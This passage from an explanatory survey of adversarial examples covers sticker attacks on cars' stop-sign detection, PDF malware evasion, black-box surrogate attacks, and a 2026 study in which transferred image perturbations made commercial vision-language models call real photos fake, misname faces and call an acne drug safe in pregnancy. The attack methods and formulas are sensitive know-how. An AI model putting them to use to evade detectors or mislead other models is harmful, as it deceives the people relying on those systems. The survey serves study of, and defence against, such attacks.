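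The 84.8% and 6.67% figures are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different access and different goals. Eykholt and colleagues had the weights and wanted the classifier to mislabel a sign they had already cropped out for it. Wang and colleagues wanted the car to miss the sign altogether, and they did not have the weights. The 6.67% figure is also not the chance of success against any given car, because the results varied by car. No attack worked on three of the cars, while two of the six sets of stickers made the fourth miss the stop sign on every run.

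Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is a kind of memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. If a car remembers every sign it detects, stickers that hide a sign have to work during the whole approach, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, then:

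chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ
chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and makes one appear 97% of the time. The usual measure, which averages over all frames, gives 50% for both. Wang and colleagues re-created Eykholt and colleagues' method as a white-box hiding attack on a research detector. The attack worked in 56.8% of frames on average, but in 10% of those taken 5 to 10 meters from the sign. By their estimate, the attack would hide the sign from a car with this kind of memory 6.6% of the time.

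Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. None of the six sets of stickers worked on the one car without it, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates probably matter too, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Earlier attacks that worked on one car may not work on others either. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistently fooling one commercial system in real driving without access to its weights. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues re-created had also worked on a commercial car when its inventors tested it, but it failed on all four cars in Wang and colleagues' tests.

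### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a vandal doesn't need adversarial stickers. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car needs to cope with missing signs anyway.

This is part of a broader complaint about research on small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit:

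| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | An advertisement that gives orders to a voice assistant |
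| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the pay-per-view example, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid, while software scans for copies of the broadcast. The pirate can't substitute a different match but can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so these changes don't have to be subtle.

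In the voice-assistant example, a voicemail or television advertisement sounds harmless to the people in the room but makes a smart speaker unlock a security system or buy something. The attacker can write the advertisement from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Gilmer and colleagues admit that for the example to hold, someone must be listening, since otherwise the sound would not need to seem harmless, and the speaker must not confirm the order out loud.

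The graffiti-like stickers fit best under non-suspicious inputs. Their one advantage over knocking the sign down is that people may not report them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but argue that attackers would like this and can usually manage without it. In 2018, they could not find a product whose attackers needed a change to be undetectable, although the photographs that misled commercial AI models in 2026 come closer to such a case.

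Yet more than fifty papers on defences had used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such an attacker could also leave the image alone and hope that the model gets it wrong. People did much the same when they posted pictures that fooled "Not Hotdog", an app that decides whether a photo contains a hot dog, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Many defences make leaving the image alone more likely to work, because they cause more errors on ordinary images.

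The main reply comes from Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper but disagrees with parts of it. He and his colleagues had meant small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score. Since each altered photo keeps the original's label, researchers get a huge supply of new test images without paying anyone to label them. A model that changes its answer on one of these images is not judging the picture as a person would, whether or not an attacker would ever use such an image. Goodfellow also objects to treating all errors alike, because errors that an attacker can find easily, repeat at will and transfer to other models are worse than the same number of scattered ones.

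That is a good case for the small budget as a test of perception, but models can pass the test without seeing as people do. Researchers hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to other attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues say it hasn't. At the time, nobody had broken the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across each digit at a random angle, and half the time six or fewer tries caused an error.

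### Where the norm and the eye disagree

The test also assumes that a change with a small norm looks small to a person, but the norm can overstate or understate how visible a change is. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it can change a large share of the pixel values. In a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest possible change under any norm.

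*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a photo in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change with an L₂ norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is invisible when spread over the whole photo, so any L₂ limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

Small changes can also alter the right answer. Changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 can turn it into a 5, and a model that still outputs "3" is then wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance adversarial example. If O(x) is the label that people give an image x, the definition is:

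f(x′) = f(x) = O(x),  O(x′) ≠ O(x)  and  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The altered image must still look like a digit. If an attacker changes a "3" until it looks like a "5", the narrow definition's formula gives the wrong result. It compares the model's output with the original label, so it counts a model as fooled if it correctly outputs "5" but not if it still outputs "3". The broad definition correctly treats "3" as the error, because the attacker has built an input that makes the model give a wrong answer.

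Tramèr and colleagues made such images by searching the MNIST training set for the nearest digit of a different class, after small rotations and shifts, and moving the original toward it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also made 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits and the handmade changes on 88%.

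They then tried these images on a model whose makers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change within an L∞ budget of 0.4 could alter its output. The proof was correct, so the model tended to keep its original label even when people saw a different digit. On the 100 automatic images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess.

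Defended models did worse than undefended ones even at smaller budgets. When the automatic attack had changed people's answers with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new answers 33% of the time. The network trained on PGD attacks of that size never did, because training had taught it to ignore changes that size, including those that change people's answers.

Choosing a better ε doesn't fix this. If ε is small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label, the model may still fail on larger changes that people ignore. If ε is any larger, training makes the model ignore some changes that people care about. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify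 a new image by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

### Attacked images that people misread

MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are much larger than the usual budget for the color photographs in CIFAR-10, which is 8/255, or about 0.03. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, the collection of attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench, beating the record at the time by about three points.

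AutoAttack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labeled those images. The people got about 64% of them right on average. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for instance because the attack had changed the image to show a recognizable animal of the wrong kind.

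Assuming people would have read all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted, from hundreds of training runs, that networks trained on attacked images would level off at about the same accuracy however much computing power they used. With 2024 methods, reaching 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's best chips.

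Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack was aimed at the network, so the 90% score is weak evidence of how people would do against an attack aimed at them. It is better read as an estimate of the share of images that still match their labels. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. Most of the gap is a real weakness of the network, since 1,902 of the images that fooled it were still readable.

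Perturbations built against ordinary networks usually look like static, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that those built against robust networks are more likely to fool people. A limit on perturbation size that is small enough for testing an ordinary network may therefore be too large for testing a robust one.

### Experiments on people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested on 38 people whether perturbations could deliberately mislead humans. They built the perturbations against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye, and relied on the effect transferring to people. The main test allowed changes of up to 32 levels out of 255 per pixel value, which are visible but don't normally stop anyone from recognizing the picture.

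Participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of patterns to cut off further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation upside down, which adds as much clutter but no longer lines up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In another test, neither answer was correct, and the changes could reach 40 levels. For example, participants might see an airplane that the attack had pushed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attacker's choice more often than they would by chance.

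Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give the size of the effect. Their first experiment matches the 2018 one down to the number of participants in each group, so it appears to be the same data. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval), with a Cohen's d of 0.66. Cohen's d measures a difference in units of the typical spread in results, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Another 50 people, who had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, misclassified 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. The perturbation may have caused some of the extra mistakes just by covering up useful details.

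Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments without a time limit and with much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat. In the most convincing version, the researchers took a picture of something else, such as an omelet, and pushed one copy toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People's choices between the same two copies depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture.

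The effect on people's forced choices was reliable but tiny. Averaged over all sizes of change, people in that experiment made the choice the attack was meant to produce 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only 2 levels, they did so 52% of the time (d = 0.18), while a network that the attack had not been built against did so 85.3% of the time. People also rarely misclassified a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 levels.

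Other researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported in 2019 that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argued in 2020 that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as color. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of the images were obviously artificial, so the dispute doesn't settle how people respond to faint changes in ordinary photos.

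These results are a problem for any definition that requires an adversarial example to fool the model without affecting people. If any measurable influence on people disqualifies an image, a change of 2 levels may be too much. If only outright mistakes disqualify it, the same image can qualify for someone who studies it but not for someone who sees it for 63 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues reject both versions, saying that an adversarial example need not be imperceptible or differ from human judgment, since otherwise one that works on people would be impossible by definition.

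A more workable standard is the answer people give about the altered image when they have plenty of time. By that standard, a model is wrong if it still labels Tramèr and colleagues' altered digit a 3, but not if it gives the same answer as everyone else about one of Bartoldson and colleagues' misleading pictures. But people with plenty of time can still be wrong or disagree, and Elsayed and colleagues accept that research on fooling people would need something better than human labels to check against. Some inputs already have this, since a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign even if every driver misreads it.

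## Malicious PDF files that pass as harmless (2013)

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked programs that sort PDF files into malicious and harmless. An altered file has to get past the program and still do its damage when someone opens it, but it doesn't have to look like the original. The attacker therefore has less to fear from onlookers than someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, where people can see and report them. The altered file is an adversarial example under the broad definition. It also fits the formula of the narrow definition if the norm measures additions to the file, although visibility plays no part here.

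### A budget counted in keywords

A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, forms and pieces of program code, and keywords in the file give each object's type. The detectors in this experiment used only the counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100, so the input for each file was a list x of about 100 whole numbers. Each detector computed a score g(x) and flagged the file as malicious if the score was above zero.

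Removing an object from a PDF is difficult without corrupting the file. Adding one is easy, because the format lets people append a new version to an existing document. Biggio and colleagues therefore let every count rise but never fall. If x⁰ is the original list and dₘₐₓ is the budget, the attacker may choose any x for which

x⁰ ≤ x  and  ‖x − x⁰‖₁ ≤ dₘₐₓ

The first condition applies to each keyword separately. Because counts can only increase, the L₁ norm in the second condition equals the total number of keyword copies added. A budget of 10 allows, for example, ten copies of one keyword or one copy each of ten different keywords.

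For images, the budget stands in for what a person might notice, but here it stands in for the disadvantages to the attacker of changing the file. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 book chapter on the same experiment, Biggio and colleagues give the example of file size. A bigger file takes longer to send, so it infects fewer computers.

### Lowering the score

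The ostrich attack looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the lowest score:

minimize g(x)  subject to  x⁰ ≤ x  and  ‖x − x⁰‖₁ ≤ dₘₐₓ

They did this because if an attacker stops as soon as the score drops below zero, the defender can catch the file again by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argued that minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker will use whatever changes are available to get the most confident wrong answer.

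The attack uses gradient descent with a projection back into the budget, much like the PGD attack that became standard for images four years later. Counts must be whole numbers, so each step makes the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction.

For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every file. The attack therefore keeps adding the keyword that lowers the score most until its count reaches 100, then moves on to the next keyword. Suppose a malicious file scores 2 and the best keyword has a weight of −0.3. Seven additions bring the score to −0.1, and the file passes. Because the limit here is on the total change, the attacker can concentrate on the most effective keyword, whereas the attack on the 3s and 7s had a separate limit for each pixel and had to spread its changes over 784 pixels.

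A second version of the attack also pulls the file toward known harmless ones:

minimize g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h)

The sum runs over n harmless files xᵢ, and λ sets its weight. Biggio and colleagues set h to 10, so a harmless file that differs by 10 keywords contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one that differs by 50 contributes 0.007. This mimicry term, as they call it, is meant to keep the attack out of regions with no training files, because the detector's scores there are close to arbitrary and a surrogate's scores may not match the target's. The same paper shows the effect on a handwritten 3. Without the mimicry term, the altered digit fooled the classifier but hardly resembled a 7, while with the term it looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

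### What the two attackers achieved

Biggio and colleagues compared an attacker with what they call perfect knowledge to one with limited knowledge. Both know the features and the type of classifier, but only the first knows the trained model. According to the 2014 chapter, neither has the training data.

The attacker with limited knowledge collects 100 files, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate on those labels. The attacker then runs the attack on the surrogate's score and relies on it transferring to the target.

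The experiment used 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues made five random splits of these files, each with half for training and half for testing. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the maximum number of additions rose from 0 to 50.

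Most of the targets were support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The linear ones missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Nonlinear ones, which compare a new file with stored training files, took somewhat more additions to fool. The attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than the one with the trained model.

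That last result may overstate what the weaker attacker can do. The surrogate's 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files, and real attackers may only have files that match less closely. Training the surrogate on the target's answers instead of the true labels also made little difference, because the target classified almost all the files correctly. The 0.5% threshold is rough too, because 0.5% of about 250 harmless files (half of 500) is roughly one file.

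### From a list of counts to a working file

Biggio and colleagues optimized lists of counts, and they argue that turning such a list back into a PDF is straightforward for these features. This step isn't straightforward for most software, because a malware detector first extracts features from a program, and there may be no working program with the features the attacker wants. An image classifier takes the image itself as input, so an attacker who has found the right pixel values already has the image.

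Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that an attack on real objects has to specify:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can change, for example by adding but not removing.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
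- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives ordinary cleaning. An earlier attack added unused permissions to Android apps, which a defender could detect and strip out.

Together, these four constraints limit what the attacker can change, as a norm does for images. Changing a real object also tends to alter features that the attacker didn't mean to touch, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They built an attack that modifies Android malware within all four constraints, and it evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app. They also found that capping the number of changed features, as earlier work had done, mattered less for real apps.

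In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov altered working PDF files to attack PDFrate, an online service that gives each file a probability of being malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, and its makers had published 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could freely change about a sixth of the features and increase another sixth. With no other knowledge of the system, they lowered the median score of 100 malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%. Access to the right features mattered far more than knowing the type of classifier and having its training data, which lowered the median only a little further, to about 28%.

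PDFrate's developers had proposed defending against an expected attack by including examples of it in the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

The rule that attackers can only add suggests a stronger defence. A detector is monotone if adding features can never lower its score:

if x ≤ x′, then g(x) ≤ g(x′)

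In a linear detector, this means that no keyword may have a negative weight. The attacker then gains nothing by adding keywords, however many, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes that lower a count. The constraint also reduces accuracy, because the detector can no longer treat any keyword as evidence that a file is harmless. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that one monotone malware detector lost 13% of its detection rate over time. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) finds that such detectors still withstand the best current attacks by addition but often perform much worse on unaltered files, and it proposes a design that reduces this loss.

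Other ways of hardening PDF detectors also have drawbacks. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) describes a hardening method that raised false positives by 1.78%, and concludes that two widely used sets of PDF features remain open to attack.

### Neural networks that only looked safer

Biggio and colleagues also attacked small neural networks with one hidden layer. Without the mimicry term, these seemed much more robust than the support vector machines because of how their score g is calculated. It is the probability that the file is malicious, calculated from a logit h with the same formula as for the 3s and 7s. By the chain rule, every slope of g contains the factor g(1 − g). When h is 0, g is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. When h is 10, g is almost 1 and the factor is about 0.000045, some 5,500 times smaller. The hidden units contribute similar factors. The score was therefore nearly flat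 for most malicious files, and the attack, which stops when a step barely improves the score, stopped after a few steps.

Files that could evade the network still existed. The mimicry term doesn't depend on the network's gradient, so it gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and the attack succeeded much more often. The term helped both the attacker who had the trained model and the one who had a surrogate, which was also a network with flat regions. Against linear detectors, which have no flat regions, mimicry only slowed the attack down.

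Šrndić and Laskov had made a similar mistake in 2013. Their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF detector worked for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed this resistance to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear detectors and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

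Defences for image classifiers repeated the error on a larger scale. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and one partly. They had a method for each way of hiding the gradient:

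- **Missing or wrong gradients:** Some defences clean up an image with a step that has no usable gradient. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker runs the step as normal but calculates the gradient as if the step had changed nothing.
- **Random gradients:** If the defence alters each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as the stop-sign attack averaged over photographs.
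- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** If a defence repeats a calculation so often that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the repetition.

The training method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on hidden gradients.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a hidden gradient: one-step attacks beat repeated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger budget doesn't help, and an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. The PDF networks probably showed the fourth sign, since an attack that stops after a few steps gains nothing from a larger budget. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that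 a defence can pass all five checks and still hide its gradients.

### Surrogates trained on a target's answers

A surrogate offers another way around a hidden gradient, because the attacker can choose one whose gradient works. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed the idea for attackers who have no large collection of examples. Their attacker starts with a few inputs, asks the target for labels and trains a surrogate F. The attacker then makes a new input from each old one:

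x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_label(x))

F_label is the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is now a step size. The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them give more information about where its boundaries are. Using random noise to create new inputs didn't work. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

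Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks on customers' data without disclosing the details. They uploaded the MNIST digits and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy that they could only query. They then trained a surrogate, starting from 150 other MNIST digits, that reached 81.20% accuracy. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples built on this surrogate with an ε of 0.3. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy was only 67.00%, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the examples, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful.

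Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google, with only 800 queries each, succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The conditions were easy, though, because the researchers had commissioned the target digit classifiers themselves, a perturbation of ε = 0.3 is plainly visible, and any wrong digit counted as a success.

| Attacker | Features | Type of model | Training data | Trained model | Target's answers |
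|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, perfect knowledge | Known | Known | Unknown | Known | Not needed |
| Biggio and colleagues, limited knowledge | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown | 100 labels |
| Šrndić and Laskov, least informed | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not needed |
| Šrndić and Laskov, most informed | Partly known | Known | Known | Unknown | Not needed |
| Papernot and colleagues | Pixels | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 800 labels or more |

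Papernot and colleagues also used surrogates to test defences. Defensive distillation stopped FGSM when they computed the gradient on the defended network, but not when they computed it on an undefended surrogate. They found the same pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples, if the examples in training had been small:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success with the target's own gradient | Success through a surrogate |
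|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker who has the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so the first two rows clearly show a hidden gradient. Training with an ε of 0.3 gave more genuine protection, at least against one-step attacks.

According to Goodfellow, who worked on this study, attackers who can query the target can improve their odds of transfer by putting in more work, while those who train on their own data depend partly on luck. Attackers can also download a ready-made surrogate, and some may want a copy of the target for its own sake.

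### Who found what first

The PDF attack and the ostrich pictures both date from 2013. Biggio and colleagues published their paper in a conference volume that year, but the free online copy dates from August 2017, which can make it look like the later paper. Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs in December 2013 and presented it in 2014. Biggio and Roli describe the two as parallel discoveries with different starting points. Biggio's group wanted to know how attackers might evade security software, while Szegedy's group was trying to visualize what networks had learned and expected that changing a label would take obvious changes to the object or its background.

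Others had evaded spam filters in 2004, before either group's work. Biggio and colleagues were the first to use gradients against nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, and to train a surrogate on the target's labels for such an attack. Biggio and Roli also mistakenly credit them with the first adversarial examples for nonlinear classifiers of MNIST digits. The digit classifier in the 2013 paper was linear, and the nonlinear targets were all PDF detectors.

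Szegedy and colleagues were first to show that deep networks for photographs fail on changes too small to see.

Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering transfer, while Biggio and Roli credit the PDF experiment. The PDF experiment has the better claim to the basic effect, because files built against a surrogate evaded a separately trained target, but the surrogate and target were always the same type of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues showed that examples also transfer between networks of different designs, and between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Their transfer rates varied widely. Between their two networks with two hidden layers, 6.6% of examples transferred in one direction and 20.3% in the other. They used the smallest perturbations they could find, and Biggio and Roli note that examples built to produce a confident wrong answer transfer better.

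Attackers evaded PDFrate, a remote system, without ever seeing its trained model. Two years later, Papernot and colleagues presented their work as the first practical attack on a remotely hosted deep network by someone who knows neither the model nor its training data. The claim holds for deep networks, and their work added a way to build the surrogate's training set from about a hundred examples.

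## Photographs that commercial AI models misread (2026)

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing and asked ChatGPT whether the event in it was real. ChatGPT answered that the event was fake, although a person would still see the moon landing in the altered photograph. Similar pictures misled models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies.

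The targets were vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. People already ask such models to check news photos and compare products. Zhang and colleagues made the altered pictures by attacking public models they had downloaded, and relied on the attacks transferring to the targets. They did not use the targets' weights or train a surrogate on the targets' answers, as Papernot and colleagues had done with MetaMind.

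### Moving a picture's embedding

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes the three parts of a typical vision-language model. The vision encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. A projector converts the embedding into a form the language model can use. The language model then writes an answer based on the converted embedding and the user's question.

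Zhang and colleagues aimed at the first part. Their surrogates were several versions of CLIP, a public model that gives a picture and a matching piece of text similar embeddings. The attacker's target can therefore be another picture or a phrase such as "fake news". If x₀ is the original picture, t the target and f₁ to fₖ the public encoders, the attack is:

maximize over x the sum of cos(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(t))  subject to  ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

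The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is cos(a, b) = a · b/(‖a‖₂‖b‖₂). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Adding up the similarities across encoders favors changes that work on all of them, and such changes are more likely to work on an unknown encoder.

Each pixel value could usually change by at most 8/255. The search ran projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps, randomly altering the picture along the way so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on one exact version of it. Zhang and colleagues then submitted the result to the commercial models. They chose a technique from 2016 to show how little an attacker needs.

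In the ostrich attack, the attacker could specify the goal as a label. A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker has to choose a target picture or phrase whose accurate description would serve the attacker's purpose. For example, to get a model to approve a dangerous mushroom, Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of a death cap so that, to the model, it resembled a photo of an edible oyster mushroom.

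### Historical events and famous faces

Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events so that models would associate them with the phrase "fake news". The events included the moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and Japan's surrender in 1945. They asked six models about each picture five times, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each answer as a success or a failure.

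In another experiment, the researchers took a photo of each of ten public figures and made nine altered versions of it, each meant to make a model identify the person as a different one of the other nine. They asked four models who was in each of the 90 altered pictures, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both refused to identify people.

| Model | "Fake news" pictures called fake | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
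|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The "fake news" results are hard to interpret because the photographs had been altered. ChatGPT described the moon landing image as "altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo", which is correct about the file even though the landing was real. Zhang and colleagues define success in one place as calling the event fake and in another as calling the image fake. The models can also detect signs of tampering. In a separate test, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT mistook a portrait and its altered version for two different people, but when asked which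 image was manipulated, they picked the right one because of its visible noise. Repeating the attack on the eight photographs with an unrelated target phrase would show how much of the effect comes from "fake news" and how much from the noise.

This problem doesn't apply to the photos of faces, because detecting noise in a photo of a singer wouldn't explain why a model names the particular actor the attacker chose.

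That is also why the two success rates for faces are so far apart. Moving the photo's embedding in nearly any direction away from the real person can make a model miss them, but making it name the chosen person requires moving the embedding into one particular region. The attacker found a perturbation that does this on the public encoders, and it may move the embedding somewhere else in the target model. Untargeted success also counts every wrong name and every failure to give one, even when the model wouldn't have recognized the face in the original photo. Grok's 54.4% targeted success rate is therefore better evidence of the attacker's control than its 95.6% untargeted rate.

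With a budget of 4/255, targeted success on the faces was close to zero for every model, and it was much higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. Some goals need a smaller budget. At 4/255, an attack that pushed a photo of an Apple Watch toward a toy watch made of candy made most of the six models recommend a Samsung watch over the Apple Watch.

In a demonstration with more serious consequences, Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug. They also found that altered pictures could get past some content filters.

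The researchers chose the pictures for these demonstrations by hand, so the results show what can happen but not how often. But an attacker can also test pictures in private and publish only one that works, which is why Zhang and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound. With a 22% chance per attempt, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 71% of the time. Attempts on the same photo probably aren't independent, so the real gain may be smaller.

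### Who must not notice

Zhang and colleagues set two conditions for a successful attack. The model's response must serve the attacker's purpose, and the conversation must look to an observer the way the attacker intends, usually like an ordinary exchange about an ordinary picture. The observer is often the user who asked the question, but for a misleading product photo it may be an auditor who inspects the listing later.

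Zhang and colleagues distinguish their attacks from jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection gets it to follow an attacker's instructions, which may be hidden in a web page or a picture. In their attacks, the model follows its rules and its user's instructions and honestly reports what it perceives, but its perception is wrong. Training it to refuse harmful requests or to be more honest therefore doesn't help. A reputation for honesty makes the attack more useful, because people are more likely to believe the model's answer.

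Zhang and colleagues work out what such attacks can achieve by imagining an attacker who can show the user one picture and the model a completely different one. Even this attacker couldn't get a model with access to current news to announce the death of a living billionaire, because no picture makes that an honest answer. But the attacker could show users a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, show the model a portrait of a living billionaire, and ask, "Who is it?" The model would correctly name the person in the portrait, and users would wrongly conclude that this person had died.

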